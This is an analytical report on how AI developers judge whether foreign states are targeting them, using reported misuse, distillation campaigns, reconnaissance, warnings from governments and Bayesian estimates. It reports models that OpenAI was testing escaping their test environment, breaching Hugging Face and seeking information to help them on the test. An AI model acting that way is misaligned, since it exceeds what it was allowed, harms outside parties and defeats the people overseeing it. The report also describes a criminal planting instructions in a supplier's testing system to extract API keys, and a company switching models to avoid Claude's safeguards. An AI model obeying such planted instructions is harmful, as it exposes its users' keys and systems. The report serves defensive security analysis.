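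The users asked how to find seriously flawed versions of a common logging program and how people build internet-wide scanners. They asked for help attacking a prominent carmaker's systems. They also asked what subjects would interest government employees, which attachment names would get past filters, and how to reword a recruitment message. None of the published queries concerned OpenAI.

OpenAI published only examples of the group's queries, so the group may also have asked about the company. The published queries suggest that the hackers were working through a varied list of victims that included OpenAI, and a routine operation would look much the same. The accounts also shouldn't count as a separate sign from the phishing emails. OpenAI found the accounts by following the campaign's infrastructure, and a group that phishes an AI company may well use its chatbot too, whether or not the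 company is a priority target.

Behaviour mattered more in two cases that OpenAI disclosed in June 2026. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and hid their location. Users in one cluster uploaded work reports about running fake social media accounts, and OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Users in the other cluster asked for risk assessments of protests and police incidents, in language typical of China's public security system. OpenAI thought these users were probably supporting the Chinese Communist Party's interests but couldn't identify the institution they worked for.

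A developer can often be fairly sure that a group of accounts belongs together and where its users are from, but much less sure who gives them orders. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. It is more tentative about GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and gathered the kind of material a state intelligence service would want, but two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group also focused its hands-on work on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. It might work for the state, hope to work for it, or sell to it.

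Shared infrastructure is becoming less reliable as evidence. Google reported in May that hackers now reach AI models through intermediary services and automated sign-ups that hide their identities. A Chinese group, APT27, had used Gemini to help write software that probably manages a network for relaying traffic through three intermediate points, which can make the traffic appear to come from home or mobile connections. Other hackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, so his requests were mixed in with legitimate customers' requests.

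A state-linked user may not know that he is using the developer's model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude instead of answering them with its own Kimi model. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing his surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. A count of Claude's military users would include him even though he did not choose to use Claude.

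### When users turn the model on its developer

The second cluster in OpenAI's June report comes closest to a public case of state-linked users turning a developer's own model against it. The users generated short comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy, and fake accounts on X posted them. Beginning in late 2025, other fake accounts on X had claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which OpenAI says was entirely false.

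OpenAI connected the two groups through the behaviour of their accounts. One of the accounts complaining about stolen data also reposted a comment that ChatGPT had written for the cluster, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. None of the false complaints appeared to contain text from ChatGPT, though. The users who attacked American policy with ChatGPT were therefore probably part of the same network as those who attacked OpenAI, but the network may not have used ChatGPT to attack OpenAI.

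OpenAI compared the campaign with earlier ones against rare earth companies. In 2022 a Chinese network of fake accounts criticised the Australian company Lynas over a planned plant in Texas, then targeted Canadian and American companies that had announced new production. China's 2021 five-year plan had named rare earth materials as a priority. The complaints about ChatGPT coincided with a new plan that gave AI similar priority.

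The comparison supports the view that Beijing regards AI as a strategic industry, which its published plans already make clear. It is much weaker evidence that an intelligence service is spending heavily to get into OpenAI. Propagandists and spies usually have separate budgets, and this campaign was cheap and attracted little or no attention. To illustrate with invented figures, if a smear like this would appear in 13% of years when OpenAI was a priority target and in 10% of other years, the likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise a 20% estimate that OpenAI is a priority target to about 25%.

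The other cluster blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. That campaign was aimed at the whole industry, so it is even less informative about any one developer.

Anthropic reports a more direct attack, but by a criminal. GTG-50020 is a Russian speaker who used to break into hotel booking and financial companies and demand money. He then planted instructions in an AI supplier's automated testing system that made it reveal its API keys for several companies' models. In a later campaign, he attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with much the same method. His stated aim was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

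From inside Anthropic, this would have looked a lot like a state operation. The attacker wanted the most advanced model, approached it through suppliers and kept trying after each failure. Those features would normally be evidence that a developer is a priority target, but Anthropic considers this attacker financially motivated. A developer that sees them should still respond urgently, because there is a criminal market for unreleased models, though it shouldn't assume that a government is behind the attack.

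### Questions about staff and systems

State-linked users would reveal more by asking a model about its own developer. They might ask which engineers manage storage for the model weights, or which companies maintain the developer's data centres.

Google has seen hackers ask such questions about other organisations. Some asked for detailed organisation charts of the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, and asked which outside firms those companies use. One tried to find the make and model of a prominent target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. A North Korean group researched technical jobs and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies so that it could pose as a recruiter.

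These questions can also give early warning. Google saw an unidentified group search for email addresses and account credentials linked to Ukraine and the defence sector, then phish all of those accounts shortly afterwards. A developer that noticed similar research on its own employees could warn them before the first phishing email arrived.

But ordinary users constantly ask about AI companies. If 10 million people use a model each month and one in 2,000 asks who runs the developer's data centres, that is 5,000 people, nearly all of them job-seekers, investors, students and journalists. If five are spies, a user who asks has a 0.1% chance of being one. It makes more sense to start with accounts that the developer has already attributed to a state and check what else they asked. If such accounts would ask about weight storage in 15% of years when the developer was a priority target and in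 2% of other years, the likelihood ratio is 7.5. Finding such a question would then raise a 20% estimate that the developer is a priority target to 65%.

Competent spies have good reason not to ask a developer's own model about that developer, since they would be showing their plans to the target. They could use a rival's model or run one on their own computers. OpenAI says that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese models. A developer that finds no questions about itself has therefore learned almost nothing about whether it is a target. Its competitors are better placed to notice such questions, because a hacker researching OpenAI's staff would more sensibly ask Claude or Gemini. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, and questions about another developer's staff would be among the most useful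 things to share.

### Distillation

The largest numbers in these reports come from distillation, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without permission by opening thousands of accounts, asking many questions and saving the answers. The competitor doesn't need to break into the developer's network and doesn't get the weights.

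In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence" based on IP addresses, account data, usage patterns and similar observations by other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* explains that the campaigns were recognizable because their prompts were so repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities. One intermediary service controlled over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these prompts with ordinary requests to hide them.

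In a letter to American senators, Anthropic then accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report added three more companies and much higher counts.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
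|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total, but allegedly ran a reseller of Claude access through a shell company |
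| SenseTime | Not named | No total, but allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors |

The other American developers have published less detail. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Google described one campaign but didn't name the culprit. Whoever ran it used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English.

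The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote, and Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said the accusations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance and that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accepts that distillation is common but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission, which Tian's argument doesn't cover.

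### Whether a company's copying shows a state's priority

Anthropic treats distillation as a national security issue, arguing that foreign companies can strip out a model's safeguards and pass its abilities on to their country's military and intelligence services. This argument is about what might happen after the copying, so it could be correct even if no official asked for it. The September report attributes the campaigns to companies and doesn't claim that the Chinese government directed them.

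Google (2026) calls distillation "a type of corporate espionage" and says it comes from private companies all over the world. It also reported no direct attacks on its leading models during 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. On Google's account, a developer should expect distillation from its competitors.

The accused companies' behaviour mostly fits that explanation. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought those models were less protected. A company that wants a better product will copy abilities from whichever developer makes it easiest, while a state that had made Anthropic a priority target would be less willing to accept a substitute.

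Some of the campaigns were persistent. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But commercial services sell access through thousands of ready-made accounts, so a company can easily come back after a ban. These services also work for several companies at once, and some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

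Distillation therefore barely changes the estimate. If it happens in 95% of years when a leading developer is a priority target and in 90% of other years, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 and a 20% estimate rises to 21%. The ratio would be higher if the developer could show that a government ministry had ordered the copying, or that the same accounts were also used to ask about the developer's internal systems.

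Preventing distillation may make theft more attractive. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Anyone who wants Mythos's abilities must get them some other way, such as by stealing the weights or gaining access through a contractor. A developer that withholds its best model will probably see less distillation of it, but that doesn't mean nobody wants the model.

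### When sophistication stops being a clue

Investigators used to treat a complex, well-organised attack as a hint that a state was responsible, since few others could afford enough skilled people. In its September report, Anthropic said sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It found a Russian espionage group, criminals and a lone political activist using AI agents to run campaigns that would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier. The activist tracked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them.

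Google reached a similar conclusion that month, which Townsend (2026) summarized in his headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. In one of Google's examples, according to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours.

If Anthropic is right, an attacker's skill, already a poor guide to a target's priority, is now also a poor guide to whether a state is involved. This weakens several signs that used to be persuasive. For example, malware written for a company's internal tools was strong evidence partly because it took skilled people weeks to write. Suppose it once turned up in 40% of years when a developer was a priority target and in 5% of other years, a ratio of 8. If AI makes such malware easier to write, those figures might become 60%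 and 20%, a ratio of 3. Finding it would then raise an estimated 20% chance that the developer is a priority target to 43%, instead of 67%.

Months of patient online contact are also becoming weaker evidence that a developer is a priority target. Google reports that hackers use AI models to keep up long, believable conversations with victims before sending anything malicious, so writing to an engineer for months may take an intelligence service very little effort. Contact in person, such as at the engineer's gym, is still informative because it requires a human. Knowledge of unpublished facts about the company's systems is also still informative, because an AI model can't generate those facts.

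The choice of target is harder to judge. In the operations Anthropic studied, people picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data, so the choice still reflects what someone wanted. But Anthropic points out that automation makes marginal targets worth attacking. When a team can attack fifty organisations instead of five, being attacked is weaker evidence that an organisation is a priority.

Anthropic based its judgment on hackers it caught using Claude, a group that probably excludes the most careful state teams. None of the operations relied on a wholly new technique, so they provide little evidence about OC5, RAND's top class of operation, whose expertise and long-standing access would still point to a leading state. The change mainly affects the middle of the range, where a developer could once tell a competent state team from a competent criminal by the amount of work involved.

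### Why the number of reported cases rises

Anthropic accused three companies of distillation in February and seven in September, and the number of exchanges it counted rose from about 16 million to about 190 million. Based on the reports, these increases could have several causes besides more copying.

Better attribution can increase the number of accounts that a developer links to a named organisation. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, and it strengthened its detection software during the year. An account that it might once have closed as ordinary fraud can now appear in a report under a company's name. The Alibaba figures may show this effect. Anthropic's September count for May to July exceeds the total in its June letter by at least 122 million exchanges, which would take about six weeks even at the campaign's peak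 of nearly 3 million a day. Unless Alibaba stayed close to that peak for most of the time after the letter's count ended, Anthropic must have attributed some of the earlier traffic after it sent the letter.

The counts also include different things. DeepSeek's total grew about eightyfold, but by July the company was allegedly forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude, so its total probably depends partly on how many requests those customers sent.

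Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. It used the February allegations to argue for American controls on chip exports, and it sent the Alibaba allegations to senators. These choices don't make the figures wrong, but disclosures may become more frequent when Congress is debating the subject.

A developer with more users will tend to find more state-linked accounts. It can correct its count for user growth and better detection, as it would with phishing reports. It should then sort the accounts by what their users wanted. If 97 of 100 accounts were used to attack other people and three were used to ask who manages the company's model storage, those three deserve most of the investigation.

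## Reconnaissance of networks, suppliers and premises

Before trying to steal model weights, an attacker studies the developer's systems, suppliers, staff and buildings. The developer sees only some of the traces this reconnaissance leaves. A cloud provider, a supplier, an employee's neighbour or the police may see others. The frequencies in the table are based on judgement rather than measurement.

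| Activity | Who can see it | How common it is without special interest in the company | What would make it stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning public servers | The developer and its cloud provider | Constant | The scans reach the developer and hardly anyone else |
| Registering lookalike web domains | Anyone who searches public records | Common for any well-known brand | The domain imitates an internal login page or an obscure supplier |
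| Testing leaked passwords and keys | The developer, or the service that the key opens | Common | Someone tries only the keys of people who manage the weights |
| Probing suppliers | The supplier | Common | The intruder searches for the developer's data and ignores other customers' |
| Watching offices and data centres | Guards, neighbours and police | Fairly common, because journalists, protesters and investors do it too | The same person turns up at employees' homes |
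| Following staff | The employee and police | Rare | Several of the people followed have access to the same system |

### Scans reach everyone

IPv4 addresses, the older and still widely used kind of internet address, are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion of them. A program that sends a million probes a second can try them all in about 72 minutes. Because scanning takes so little time and equipment, criminals, states, universities and security companies all do it. A developer's servers are practically certain to be scanned in a given year whether or not the company is a priority target, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

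A rise in scanning is weak evidence of targeting, because many people search for vulnerable machines whenever a flaw in popular software is published. A developer can measure this background by renting a few internet addresses with no visible connection to the company and recording which sources probe them. Suppose 10,000 sources probe the developer in a month, and 9,960 of them also probe these decoys. The other 40 are worth investigating, although some will be customers with faulty software. A careful attacker might not be among them, because an attacker can buy scan results from commercial services and learn about the developer's servers without sending them any traffic.

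### Activity that needs inside knowledge

An attempt to log in to a storage system whose name appears only in internal documents is much stronger evidence, because a program that tries every address on the internet would not come up with that name. Suppose such an attempt occurs in 15% of years when the developer is a priority target and in 1.5% of other years. The likelihood ratio is then 10, which raises an estimated 20% chance that the developer is a priority target to 71%.

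Before using that ratio, the head of security should check whether the name really was internal. It may have appeared in a job advertisement, a conference talk, a former employee's CV or, less obviously, a certificate log. When a company puts an encrypted website online, the certificate that proves the site's identity normally goes into a public log, often with the server's full name. A server named after an unreleased model can therefore reveal the name before anyone announces the model. If the name was already public, the ratio might be only 2 and the estimate 33%.

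Developers can use the same logs to look for imitations of their own websites, because a convincing fake site needs a certificate too. Most fakes will belong to criminals who want customers' passwords or card numbers. A fake login page for the firm that services the developer's data-centre cooling would be more worrying, since few outsiders would know which firm that was.

### Theft from 400 organisations

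An attacker can get deep into a company's network without targeting that company specifically. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes hackers who stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations, including the Japanese investment firm SoftBank and Harvard University. They searched certificate logs for new servers, checked whether each ran a particular kind of software, and used a known flaw to break in. They moved through victims' internal networks, collected keys to cloud services, code repositories, AI services and cryptocurrency wallets, and automatically checked which keys still worked. Cimpanu doesn't link the campaign to any state.

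If an AI developer had been one of the victims, its security team would have seen someone find a new server, break in, explore the internal network and take keys to its code and AI services. That would have looked like a deliberate operation against the company. CloudSEK, a security firm that investigated the campaign, had gained access to some of the hackers' infrastructure, so it could see that they were not singling out one company. It recovered a log of stolen data that had more than 1.9 million lines and covered only ten days.

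A selective operation would choose the developer first and then look for any way in, whereas these hackers attacked anyone who had a particular flaw. A team that wanted model weights would have little use for cryptocurrency keys. It would probably use one or two stolen passwords quietly instead of testing everything it had, and if the developer fixed the flaw, it would return by another route.

A state could also buy a key that criminals had stolen indiscriminately, then use it months later to look for the developer's model weights. The theft would be weak evidence that the developer was a priority target, but the later use of the key would be stronger evidence. When replacing stolen keys, a developer could disable the old ones and set an alert for any further attempt to use them, which would give it a chance to see who tried.

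CloudSEK calls this campaign React2Keys, while a team that apparently spotted it two weeks earlier called it React2Steal. As with SweetSpecter, anyone counting incidents could therefore count it twice.

### Break-ins at suppliers

The same issue of Cimpanu's newsletter also gives an idea of how often suppliers are attacked. It mentions a breach at a waste-management software company that affected more than 150 Flemish municipalities, a suspected attack on a German cloud provider, and the theft of customer data and cloud keys from easyDNS, a domain registrar.

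Suppose a large developer has 300 suppliers and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. On average, about six suppliers would be breached each year, and the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8%. In more than half of years, three or more would fall in the same quarter. Having the developer as a common customer would not show that it was the target, because every supplier on the list shares that link. To judge whether it was, the developer's security team needs to know what the intruders looked for once inside. Usually only the supplier can find this out, and it may not have kept the necessary logs.

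In two break-ins from 2026, the intruders wanted AI developers' models. An unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, though the account of that breach does not attribute it to a state. A criminal Anthropic calls GTG-50020 broke into an AI supplier's testing system and obtained keys to several companies' models. These cases show that intruders can reach a developer's products through its suppliers, but they aren't evidence that a state has made any developer a priority.

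### Hugging Face and the missing hypothesis

Many developers depend on Hugging Face because it hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes the following days of speculation about who was responsible.

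On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible for the incident. The company had been testing their hacking abilities with some of their usual restrictions relaxed. The models, including one not yet released, had escaped the test environment and searched for information that would help them on the test. OpenAI said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

An analyst who considered only states and criminals on 17 July would have reached the wrong answer even with sensible estimates. Suppose she believed that states carry out 30% of serious intrusions at companies like Hugging Face and criminals the other 70%. If she also judged that a state was four times as likely as a criminal to use such a capable AI agent, the probability that a state was responsible would rise to 63%. The true explanation would stay at zero, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability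 of an unlisted hypothesis. Heuer's table of hypotheses should therefore include a column for "something else", with a probability well above zero. For attacks by AI agents, it now also needs a column for another developer's tests.

A developer that used Hugging Face might have wondered whether the attacker was after the data it kept there. If it had given the breach a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raised its estimate from 20% to 27%, it should have returned to 20% after OpenAI's statement. That correction is easier for a team that wrote down the ratio than for one whose members had simply become more worried.

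The case is a poor guide to how quickly anyone can attribute an operation to a state. OpenAI identified the attacker by investigating its own tests, and published what it found. An intelligence service would have had strong reason to stay silent. Hugging Face would then have had to rely on its own logs and outside investigators.

The breach exposed weaknesses in Hugging Face's defences before anyone knew who was behind it. A state with similar tools could have exploited the same weaknesses, so the company had no reason to wait for attribution before fixing them.

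### Watching and following staff

Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, is accused of following a Palantir employee. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) lists four charges: conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking, and fraud involving identity documents. He pleaded not guilty to all four on 24 November and remains in custody, according to *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that cites court documents. His next hearing is on 17 December.

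The court documents don't name the company, but a person familiar with the investigation identified it as Palantir, according to *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The indictment summarised in CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* alleges an attempt to gather information as well as intimidation. Handlers allegedly recruited D'iu through Telegram and told him he was working for "the Motherland". He entered the United States from Mexico in July, and his handlers sent him to a café near the company's Palo Alto office to photograph employees' laptop screens. They also told him to leave his own computer near the company so they could control it remotely and try to collect information from employees.

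He looked up employees' home addresses in August. On 3 September he followed one of the company's employees for almost 30 miles, running a red light to keep up, until she called the emergency services, who directed her to a police station. After the police contacted him, he changed his car and phone number and went to Nevada, then returned to continue his assignments. The FBI later found about $18,000 in cash, a forged American passport and a notebook with ten addresses. The Straits Times reports that at least five of the addresses were linked to employees' homes.

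If the allegations are true, Russia was deliberately targeting Palantir, but it is less clear whether the company was a priority target. Sending a man across a border with false papers takes more commitment than sending an email, and he went back to work after the police had spoken to him. But his handlers recruited him through an app, his driving doesn't suggest much training, and the known expenses are far below the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state operation.

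A technology industry source told the BBC that Russia had targeted Palantir repeatedly and was becoming more aggressive, according to the Romanian report *Un rus ar fi spionat angajații unei companii din SUA* (Știrile ProTV). The source also said this was the first time anyone had found a Russian agent on American soil trying to spy on the company. Repeated attempts followed by a new, riskier method are better evidence that a company is a priority target than anything D'iu allegedly did by himself, but the evidence for them comes from one anonymous source. As an illustration with invented figures, if a discovery like this would occur in 10% of years when a company was a priority target and in 2% of other years, it would raise the estimated probability that the company is a priority target from 20% to 56%.

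An AI developer with military customers could attract the same kind of attention that Palantir allegedly attracted by supporting Ukraine. Its head of security would then have to work out whether someone watching from a café was interested in the model weights or in the company's military work.

Palantir's network monitoring could not have detected the man looking up addresses or following a car. An employee noticed him because he was clumsy. A developer can improve its chances of noticing such surveillance by giving staff one number to call about strangers near the office or their homes, and by comparing the reports. An employee who sees the same car twice may think nothing of it until a colleague describes it too.

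AI developers have been tightening access to their buildings. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Locked doors can also record every badge that fails to open them, which provides better evidence than an open office where nobody records who walks past the researchers' desks. Most failures will be mistakes, but one badge that fails at several restricted doors is worth investigating.

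Insiders don't need this kind of reconnaissance. Hindustan Times reports that the room where Alfozan allegedly hid his recorder was used for meetings on technical research and commercial partnerships, but an OpenAI engineer could have known that from his ordinary work.

### Who holds the missing evidence

Reconnaissance seldom becomes public unless it leads to a break-in or an arrest. Data breach laws generally apply once someone has exposed or taken data, so a developer that notices a suspicious scan or a stranger outside its office usually has no duty to publish anything. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that foreign services rarely study AI developers.

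Some comparisons require private records. The developer knows which system names are secret and which employees can access the weights. Its cloud provider can check whether a suspicious source targeted one customer or many, and can see attacks on its own management systems that never appear in a customer's logs. A government may have border records, intercepted messages or a source inside the foreign service, any of which could link a man watching the developer's offices from a café to his handlers.

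These records are most useful in combination. Suppose a developer sees a few failed logins to its storage systems, which it would expect in 60% of years if it were a priority target and in 40% of other years. That ratio of 1.5 raises the estimated probability that it is a priority target from 20% to 27%. The cloud provider then confirms that the same source tried no other customer. If failed logins aimed only at the developer would occur in 30% of years when it was a priority target and in 5% of other years, the ratio for the whole event is 6, which raises the original 20% to 60%. This check works only if the provider is willing to look and still has the logs, so the developer should settle both points in the contract in advance.

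## Warnings from governments and disclosures by developers

A government that has intercepted a foreign service's messages, or has a source inside the service, may know that a developer is a priority target, which the developer itself can only infer. But agencies write most warnings for thousands of readers, so a typical warning reveals very little about any one of them. The table orders official warnings by how much they reveal about a single developer. Its likelihood ratios are invented.

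| Kind of warning | Who receives it | What it reveals about one developer | Likelihood ratio | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General bulletin | The public | Almost nothing | 1 | 20% |
| Sector alert | Companies in one industry | Interest in the industry | 1.05 | 21% |
| Public statement at an arrest | The public | One alleged act | 1.3 | 25% |
| Private notification that names the company | A few people at the company | A specific threat | 4 | 50% |
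| Classified briefing | Staff with security clearances | Perhaps the foreign service's actual orders | 10 | 71% |

A warning is weaker evidence that a particular company is a priority target when more companies receive it. Suppose each of 20 AI developers has an independent 20% chance of being a priority target, and an agency that is never wrong alerts all 20 whenever at least one of them is. The agency would send the alert 98.8% of the time (1 − 0.8^20), so the alert would raise each company's probability only from 20% to 20.2% (0.2 / 0.988). If the agency watched three companies and followed the same rule, an alert would raise each one's probability to 41% (0.2 / 0.488). Real agencies make mistakes, so the real increases would be smaller. It would still help a head of security who receives a warning to ask the agency how many other companies it told.

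A classified briefing isn't always specific, because agencies also classify general assessments. A briefing given to twenty companies may contain little that newspapers haven't already reported.

### Why the most specific warnings are private

Agencies keep specific warnings private mainly to protect their sources. If a government announced that a foreign service had ordered its officers to copy one company's model weights, the service would look for the leak and change its methods. A general bulletin about threats to AI doesn't carry this risk.

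A targeted company may not want publicity. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) cites former FBI officials who say that technology companies and the government have sometimes played down suspected espionage to protect the companies' business. It also describes a previously unreported case from the late 1980s, in which FBI agents suspected an employee of a Silicon Valley firm of working for China and asked the chief executive for help while they followed the man and tapped his phone.

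The agents in that case approached the company when they needed its cooperation, which may not have been when a warning would have helped it most. American intelligence agencies have no general duty to give such warnings. A 2015 directive requires them to warn people of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but it doesn't cover the theft of company secrets.

A private notification may be just a visit or call from an FBI agent, so it helps if the local field office already knows whom to contact. Companies that hold government security clearances also deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which collects their reports of suspicious contacts. According to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, a DCSA official said in August 2025 that these reports had let the agency identify specific companies and people who might be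 at risk.

Only people with a security clearance can attend a classified briefing, and they can't repeat what they hear to colleagues without one. The head of security might learn that a state is targeting the company's storage system and be unable to tell the engineers who run it why they have to rebuild it. She can ask for an unclassified version, but it will probably omit the source, which she would need to judge whether the warning is independent of the evidence she already has.

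### Official guidance that mentions AI

In August 2025, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) published *Safeguarding Academia*, a bulletin for universities. It called China the "broadest, most active, and persistent espionage threat" to the United States and said that China tries to recruit American experts in fields such as AI and quantum technology. Brading's *AFOSI, NCSC, partners alert academia to foreign threats*, an Air Force account, adds that the bulletin also covers start-ups. For example, it warns founders that foreign judges at pitch competitions may collect their proprietary data.

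This advice is sensible, but it applies equally to biotechnology laboratories and AI developers, so it doesn't change the estimate of whether any particular developer is a priority target. The same is true of the joint notice about online recruitment that the Five Eyes agencies issued in June 2026.

The heads of those countries' intelligence services gave technology companies a more pointed warning in 2023, at a rare joint public appearance at Stanford University. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, told an audience of executives, investors and officials that anyone working at the forefront of technology is of geopolitical interest. Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* (2026), an Albanian article, quotes the remark as even more relevant now. Because the warning fits both 2023 and 2026, it can't show that anything changed in between.

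### What DCSA counted

The DCSA's latest annual report has a much more precise figure, though for a different group of companies. The agency counted roughly 2,900 foreign collection incidents in fiscal year 2025, drawn from more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026).

The reports came from "cleared" contractors, which are companies or people the government allows to handle classified information, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026). An AI developer without such clearance doesn't file these reports, so the count would miss an approach to its staff. The agency listed AI-enabled software among the technologies that foreigners wanted, but the top three categories were electronics, aeronautic systems, and a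 mixed group of services and other products. Electronics had replaced software in the top three since the previous report. The ranking partly reflects what cleared companies make, so it is poor evidence of declining interest in AI.

The totals are also hard to compare over time. The DCSA official who spoke in August 2025 gave annual figures of 30,000 suspicious contacts and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. The New York Times reported that incidents rose 7% from the previous year, but comparing the 2,900 incidents with those credible reports would suggest that foreign collection fell by 28% to 42%. Several credible reports can describe one incident, which might explain the gap.

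The DCSA's findings about methods are more useful to a developer. The most common method was the exploitation of experts, at 28% of incidents, often through requests for consultations, peer reviews or conference appearances. The collectors the agency identified were most often commercial entities. An AI researcher should report a request from an unknown foreign institute to review a paper, but thousands of engineers who build aircraft and radios could receive much the same request, so it doesn't by itself show that the developer is a priority target.

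### What officials say after an arrest

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. In an accompanying statement, reproduced in PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel said that protecting American "SI innovation" (super intelligence, the department's term for AI) was essential to economic strength and national security, and that the FBI saw it as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) quotes a similar post by Patel on X.

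Patel was describing the FBI's priorities, which might be quite different from a foreign state's. The FBI could reasonably rank AI companies near the top because their technology is valuable, even if no state had increased its efforts against them. Patel was also talking about the whole American industry.

The statement also gave OpenAI no new evidence about who was behind the recorder. OpenAI had found the recorder and called the FBI itself, and prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had acted for a foreign government. If OpenAI's security team had already revised its estimate when it found the recorder, Patel's statement gave it no reason to do so again. The statement might make the team more confident that the FBI will respond the next time the team calls.

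Official announcements can also go out of date, as the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* did when the judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions.

Some statements made at arrests are about AI but not AI developers. When prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said that foreign adversaries were using "increasingly brazen schemes" to obtain American technology (Justice Department, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). His remarks amount to a warning to the whole sector, and the alleged buyers wanted hardware, which they could purchase without access to a developer's systems.

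### What silence means when enforcement shrinks

On 2 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The Justice and Commerce Departments had created it under President Biden to combat the theft of strategic technology and breaches of export controls. Key4biz reports that the strike force had brought criminal proceedings in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House rejected criticism and pointed to a 42% rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025.

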